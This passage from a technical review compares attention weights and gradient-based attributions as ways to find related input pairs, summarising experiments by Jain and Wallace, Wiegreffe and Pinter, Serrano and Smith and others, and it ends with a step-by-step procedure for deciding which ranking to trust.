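Suppose also that Z and both noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Last week's absences, Xₜ₋₁, are Zₜ₋₂ plus noise, so they contain information about the outbreak that affects this week's admissions. The best forecast of Yₜ is half of Xₜ₋₁, which has a derivative of 0.5 everywhere. The remaining variance is 1.5, so H is 0.25/1.5 ≈ 0.17. The rule "H is greater than zero" therefore gives an edge from absences to admissions, although keeping more pupils at home would not increase admissions.

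More data would not help, because the forecast is already the best possible. The gradient is faithful, since the forecast depends on absences. Attention would have the same problem, because any network that makes this forecast has to use the absences.

No method could detect the error from these two series alone. The data would have the same distribution if absences directly caused admissions, with Yₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ plus noise of variance 1.5, and there were no outbreaks.

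Wang and colleagues tested the effect of hidden variables by adding up to ten of them to the linear simulation. The Transformer's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.60:

| Hidden variables | True edges between measured variables (approximate) | Edges proposed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 30 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 23 | 30 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
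| 10 | 13 | 30 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

(The two columns of edge counts follow from the precision, recall and error counts that they report.)

The top-k rule could explain the whole decline in F1, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false edges from hidden variables. The number of true edges fell from about 27 to 13, while the number of edges selected stayed at 30. Recall was 1.00 throughout, so the 30 included every true edge, and even a perfect ranking would have had the same F1. Finding out whether hidden variables also made the ranking worse would require checking whether false edges ranked above true ones.

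The other methods give better evidence because they determine the number of edges themselves. PCMCI returned about 25 false edges without hidden variables and 53 with ten hidden variables, even though there were fewer true edges to find. DYNOTEARS, which penalises extra edges, returned no false edges and kept an F1 of at least 0.93.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues pass the Transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden variables. L-PCMCI tests only the edges the Transformer proposed, which greatly reduces the number of tests. They report that the combination was substantially more accurate than the Transformer alone. Part of the gain may come simply from removing surplus edges, which the top-k rule can't do. They also suggest combining the Transformer with PCMCI+, another version, for effects within a single time step.

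### Inputs that determine each other

Gradients can also give misleading edges when one input is an exact function of another. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example where x₂ always equals δx₁. One model forecasts βx₂, and another forecasts βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The bracketed term is always zero, so the two models make the same forecasts. But the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 in the first model and −γδ in the second.

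The paper tested four gradient methods, including saliency and integrated gradients. All four gave x₁ a score of zero in the first model and a positive score in the second. The paper counts the positive score as a false edge because x₁ adds nothing once x₂ is known. But x₁ and x₂ fully determine each other, so by the same criterion x₂ should have no edge either, and the data can't show which of the two is the cause.

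The theorem excludes this case by requiring that every combination of input values within some range be possible. Real datasets can easily violate this condition, for instance if they include the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Analysts can drop one of the two series before training or give the pair a single joint score.

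## What low agreement says about which method to trust

Much of the debate about whether to trust attention weights or gradients goes back to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that attention doesn't explain a network's predictions, partly because it disagrees with gradients. Most experiments in this debate measure how important each word is to a single prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. This gives 100 scores for a 100-word text, while scoring all ordered pairs of positions would give 10,000. A method could pick out the right words and still pair them wrongly, so the results only partly apply to pair scores.

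### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads a text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. For comparison, they also trained networks with a simple encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer. For every text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held constant. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The table shows the average tau on five of their datasets, as a range where they report each class separately.

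| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM | Simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia | Type of anemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| bAbI 2 | Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

Their argument has three steps:

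1. Gradients are a fair standard for how much each word matters, so weights that explain a prediction should agree with them.
2. In the BiLSTMs, attention weights agree with gradients only weakly.
3. Attention weights therefore don't explain these predictions.

Jain and Wallace don't regard gradients as ground truth. To support step 1, they deleted words one at a time and found that the effects mostly agreed better with gradients than with attention. This helps, but gradients and deletions both measure how the output responds to a changed input, so one would expect them to agree with each other more than with attention.

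Jain and Wallace also looked for alternative attention weights that give the same prediction. For one film review, the network put a high weight on "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Moving the weight to "was" left the probability at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by at most 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words seem to determine the diagnosis.

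### Words and hidden states

The difference between the two encoders comes largely from the formula for the gradient. With the simple encoder, each word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient score, as it is for a single attention head, so some agreement is built into the comparison.

In a BiLSTM, word t also affects the hidden states at other positions. Its gradient score therefore adds up contributions from all of them:

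|σ′ Σₛ αₛ θ·(∂hₛ/∂xₜ)xₜ|

Here αₛ and hₛ are the attention weight and hidden state at position s, xₜ is the embedding of word t, θ contains the weights of the final layer, and σ′ is the derivative of the function that turns the final score into a probability.

If "waste" affects the prediction mostly through the next word's hidden state, the gradient score is high for "waste" while the attention weight is high for the next word. Both can be correct, because the gradient score is for a word and the attention weight is for a hidden state. Jain and Wallace also suspect that hidden states mix information from different words in this way, which would fit the finding that training LSTMs to have more diverse hidden states usually raised the agreement. The low correlations therefore don't show that the weights are uninformative about the hidden states.

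### Alternative weights and the networks that produce them

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose those weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes attention, so there may be no trained network that produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding another set of weights doesn't make the original set wrong.

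"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions with equal weights on all positions. On 20 Newsgroups, the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, whereas on the diabetes data it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The attention weights therefore hardly matter on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset with the lowest agreement, which makes it a poor test of attention. This doesn't explain low agreement in general, though. On AG News, a set of news articles, equal weights also worked almost as well (0.960 against 0.964), but the agreement was much higher, at 0.35 to 0.42.

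They then trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the effect was smaller than when Jain and Wallace chose weights for each text. On IMDb film reviews, one such network differed from the original by only 0.014 in its average predicted probability, and its F1 score was within 0.004 of the original's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two networks' attention weights were, was 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69.

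To find out whether the two sets of weights were equally good, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each to a simpler network that processes words separately. They trained this network to make the same predictions with the given weights, and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
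| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler network on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The deliberately different weights usually did much worse, with anemia as the exception. But this test measures recovery more than faithfulness, because it shows whether the weights are useful to another network, not whether the original network's predictions depended on the words with high weights. Some of the benefit may come from context, since the LSTM had processed the whole text before it computed the weights.

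Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers should be careful about treating it as the only faithful one. Their results weaken the argument from alternative weights more than the argument from correlations. The argument from correlations depends on whether gradients are a fair standard.

### Are gradients a fair standard?

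Bastings and Filippova argue that which method to trust depends on who wants the explanation and why. In most of the debate, the implied user is a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Gradient and deletion methods were designed for that purpose. Bastings and Filippova ask why people don't use gradients in the first place if gradients are good enough to judge attention. Attention takes slightly less computation, but a backward pass doesn't take much either.

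There is also a mathematical argument for gradients. Two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same input gradients, even if their internal computations differ. Their attention weights can differ completely, and one network may have none. This is an obvious disadvantage of attention weights if the question is only how the output depends on the input.

These arguments support using gradients to study a network's predictions, but they don't imply that gradients recover more true pairs. In Thorstenson's protein experiments, ten selected attention heads recovered more contacts than the categorical Jacobian. Bastings and Filippova limit their case to one goal and one kind of user. They also warn that findings from text classification may not generalise to tasks such as translation, where replacing the attention weights with equal ones makes a network perform much worse.

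"Gradients" isn't a single standard either. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five accepted methods in a BiLSTM and in DistilBERT, a small Transformer. Besides integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they used LIME and two approximations of Shapley values. For DistilBERT, they calculated attention by rollout. The table shows the average Kendall's tau for some of these comparisons:

| Methods compared | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI |
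|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Jain and Wallace's argument is strongest for film reviews in the BiLSTM, where attention was the outlier. In DistilBERT, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed with each other no better than either agreed with attention. By Jain and Wallace's reasoning, one could use integrated gradients to argue that DeepLIFT doesn't explain predictions, or vice versa. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention.

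Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is more informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. The two approximations of Shapley values had a tau of 0.81 in the BiLSTM on SST-2 but 0.04 in DistilBERT. At least one of them must therefore rank DistilBERT's words poorly, although noise among unimportant words may account for part of the gap. Low agreement between attention weights and gradients does not imply that either ranks words poorly, because they measure different quantities.

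### What overlap can prove

Two lists of pairs can have low overlap even when neither contains an error. Suppose there are 200 true pairs among 10,000 candidates, and the top 20 pairs of each method are all true. If each list is a random draw from the true pairs, the lists share 20²/200 = 2 pairs on average, so 90% of each list is missing from the other. That overlap is still 50 times the 0.04 pairs expected if both lists were drawn at random from all 10,000 candidates.

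Low overlap between two lists proves that some pairs are false only if the lists together contain more different pairs than there are true pairs. Two lists of N pairs each, with s pairs in common, contain 2N − s different pairs. If only T pairs are true, at least 2N − s − T of the listed pairs must be false. With N = 150, s = 60 and T = 200, at least 40 are false, though the calculation doesn't show which list they are in. With N = 20, s = 2 and the same T, the lists contain 38 different pairs, which could all be true.

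In Ota's first DNA model, the top 20 positions by attention and the top 20 by gradient had 2.2 positions in common on average. The lists would overlap by about this much if 180 of the 896 positions were relevant and both lists contained only relevant positions, but they could also do so if both contained few relevant ones and both methods happened to give high scores to the same part of the DNA window.

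High overlap can be equally misleading, because a hidden common cause can affect both methods in the same way. Suppose a fault in one of two laboratories makes the readings for 40 unrelated genes too high, so these genes rise and fall together in the combined data. Attention and gradients may then rank the same 20 pairs of these genes highest, although none of them is a regulatory link.

### Removing attention weights

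A more direct test is to change the network or its input and see which ranking better predicts the result. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with networks that classify questions by topic or predict review ratings. They set attention weights to zero one after another in ranked order, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the predicted class changed, which should be few if the ranking is good.

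They removed the weights in four orders: by size, by the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. Like Maka and colleagues, they took gradients with respect to attention weights, not words. The test therefore covers only the attention layer and what follows it, so the mixing of words in earlier layers can't make a correct ranking of the hidden states look wrong.

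Attention usually did better than random order but worse than gradients. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder that mixes information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and the product of the two was often best.

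Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign. If the network predicts a good rating and one of the largest attention weights is on "dull", removing that weight strengthens the prediction and delays the change of class. Removing weights in gradient order removes the evidence for the predicted class first. This helps explain a decision, but it matters less for finding related pairs, since an input that lowers an output is just as related to it as one that raises it.

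The networks also had a lot of redundancy. In the networks with recurrent encoders that Serrano and Smith describe in most detail, removing the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged more than 84% of the time. When attention covered hundreds of words, a large share of the weights often had to be removed before the prediction changed, even in the better orders. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words needed fewer removals, and networks without an encoder needed fewer still. If a recurrent encoder spreads the same evidence over many hidden states, two short lists can contain different states that carry that evidence, so low overlap between the lists doesn't mean that either is wrong.

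### Deleting and replacing words in language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradients in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. If s(x) is the model's score for the predicted answer with the full text, s(r) the score with only the kept tokens, and s(∅) the score with no text, the share that remains is

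(s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

For example, if these scores are 0.78, 0.72 and 0.50, the kept tokens preserve 0.22/0.28 = 79% of the prediction. This was repeated with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the method's tokens beat, so a method no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%.

On SST-2, whose texts are short, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models. Attention averaged 57%, which is not far above chance, and gradients averaged 47%. Across the four English datasets, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random tokens, and 14 of these 18 used gradients. In Llama 3.1, for instance, the gradient ranked "a" above the adjectives "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" in the same phrase. Such failures would be easy to miss without the random sets, because even a few randomly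 chosen words can preserve part of a prediction.

Basu and Chakraborty then replaced the low-scoring tokens with tokens from other texts, instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI, the win rate for attention fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, which is worse than chance, while the rate for gradients barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Deletion alone would therefore have suggested that the two methods were about equally faithful, with attention slightly ahead, even though only gradients did well under replacement.

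Neither deletion nor replacement is clearly the right test. Deleting 80% of a sentence leaves a fragment unlike normal text, while replacement adds words that may interfere with the ones the method selected. On long film reviews, attention usually had a higher win rate with replacement than with deletion. For Llama 3.2 on IMDb, the rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. In other cases the choice of test made almost no difference, such as Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, where attention scored 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both tests and treating a large gap between the results as uncertainty about the method's faithfulness.

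Changing the wording of the prompt could also reverse which method did better. For GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rates were 72.7% for attention and 62.0% for gradients with one prompt, but 43.4% and 55.2% with a shorter one. All of these attention scores are averages over every layer and head, so selected heads or value weighting might give different results.

Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition. This may be useful for some applications, but Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest it is a poor test of faithfulness. For three models on e-SNLI, the correlation between a method's win rate and its overlap with words people had highlighted was below 0.04. The samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

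### Keeping the same amount of text

Tests of this kind can also favour a method because it keeps more words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in an earlier test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On IMDb, that test kept 80 words on average with random scores, 21 with saliency and 17 with attention. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text, then average the results over shares from 5% to 95%.

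The table shows how well a model preserves its output when given only the high-scoring words, and how much its output changes when those words are removed. Higher is better for both. The scores are averages over five datasets, and the attention weights come from the last layer.

| Model and test | Attention | Saliency | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, keeping high-scoring words | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
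| Mistral 7B, keeping high-scoring words | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, removing high-scoring words | 0.768 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B, removing high-scoring words | 0.507 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.499 |

When the models kept the high-scoring words, attention and gradients were almost equal, and both did better than random scores. When those words were removed, the apparent advantage of gradients in Llama came from one dataset, BoolQ, whose values are several times larger than most of the others. Without BoolQ, the Llama averages are 0.57 for attention, 0.54 for saliency, 0.55 for gradient times input and 0.50 for random scores.

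Huang and Chan also found that the methods mostly beat random scores only when more than half of the input was kept. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use only the top of a ranking. They leave open whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task.

### Rankings that training can change

Training can also change attention weights or gradients almost independently of the predictions. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added a penalty to the training loss for attention to chosen words:

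−λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on those words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, a BiLSTM had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, which it could do perfectly from the pronouns. Without pronouns, its accuracy was 63.3%. With the penalty, the share of attention on pronouns fell from 96.8% to practically zero, while accuracy stayed at 100%. The network must still have used the pronouns, so its attention weights did not show which words it relied on.

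Pruthi and colleagues found several ways in which networks do this. Recurrent connections can carry information from a pronoun to the hidden states of nearby words, which the penalty doesn't affect. Where the network can't move information this way, it tends to make the pronoun's vector longer to compensate for the small weight. Weighting attention by vector length would reveal the longer vectors but not the moved information. However, when the important words made up almost half of the text, a strong penalty reduced a simple network's accuracy from 70.7% to 48.4%, about the level it had without those words.

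Gradients can also be manipulated. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a network with a second one that dominates the gradients but doesn't affect the predictions. This let them concentrate the gradients on words such as "the" and "of", which had nothing to do with the task. The method works because a function can have tiny values and still have a large derivative. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its derivative by up to 10. The added term would barely affect a test that replaces a whole input and measures the change in output.

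The manipulation experiments show that accurate predictions alone don't determine either ranking. This is relevant even to someone who wants to find protein contacts and has no reason to manipulate a network, because ordinary training can also lead to different rankings. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting points, the attention weights were stable on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. A comparison based on a single trained network can't separate differences between the methods from variation caused by the starting point.

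### A procedure for choosing

To decide between two rankings that disagree, one can go through six steps.

1. *State the question.* Decide whether the aim is to find out what the network depends on or which pairs are related in the world. Changing the input tests the former, while known pairs test the latter.

2. *Fix both recipes.* Choose the output, the norm and the order of averaging for gradients, and the layers, heads and weighting for attention, before looking at the results. If known pairs help to choose attention heads, the gradient method should have the same pairs available for its own choices.

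3. *Measure agreement against chance and against a ceiling.* For chance, shuffle the scores among pairs at the same distance. For the ceiling, apply the same method to several networks trained from different starting points. Suppose the two top-20 lists share 8 pairs, shuffled lists share 3 on average, and repeated runs of each method share 15. The agreement is then (8 − 3)/(15 − 3) = 42% of the way from chance to the ceiling, which is more informative than an overlap of 40%.

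4. *Compare both methods with simple baselines.* Rank the pairs by distance, by correlation in the data, or by how variable each item is. In Kendiukhov's gene experiments, variance alone recovered affected genes better than attention did, so this step can end the comparison early.

5. *Change the inputs of the pairs where the methods differ.* For a pair that is on only one list, change one input and measure the effect on the other position's output. Use both deletion and replacement, and include random pairs at the same distance for comparison. If several inputs may do the same job, change them together as well.

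6. *Check the same pairs against known relationships.* Use only known pairs that played no part in choosing the heads or any other setting.

Steps 5 and 6 focus on pairs that appear on only one list because shared pairs affect both methods' precision equally. If two lists of 100 pairs share 74, as in Thorstenson's protein comparison, any difference in precision comes from the 26 remaining pairs on each list. If 15 of attention's 26 pairs are true and 6 of the gradient's are, attention's precision is nine percentage points higher. Measuring this difference requires checking 52 pairs, instead of all 126 on the two lists. Pairs within one protein or text aren't independent, so the comparison should cover many proteins or texts.

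The results support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The methods agree, but a simple baseline gives the same pairs | The agreement supports neither method |
| The methods agree beyond the baseline, and changing the inputs confirms the pairs | The network depends on these pairs, but they may not be related in the world |
| The methods disagree, and changing the inputs favours one | Use that method to study the network's predictions |
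| The methods disagree, and known pairs favour one | Use that method to look for more pairs of the same kind |
| The methods disagree, but both recover many known pairs | Follow up pairs from both lists |
| Neither method beats the baseline on known pairs | Trust neither ranking; the network may not have learned the pairs |
| Deletion and replacement favour different methods | Leave the question of faithfulness open |

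Steps 5 and 6 can favour different methods without contradicting each other. In the simulated drug experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, the less faithful ranking recovered more of the causal genes.

Known pairs can also be unrepresentative. For example, most validated enhancers lie close to their gene, so a method that favours short distances will look good on them even if it misses distant enhancers. Comparing the methods separately at short and long distances would show whether the advantage holds for untested pairs.
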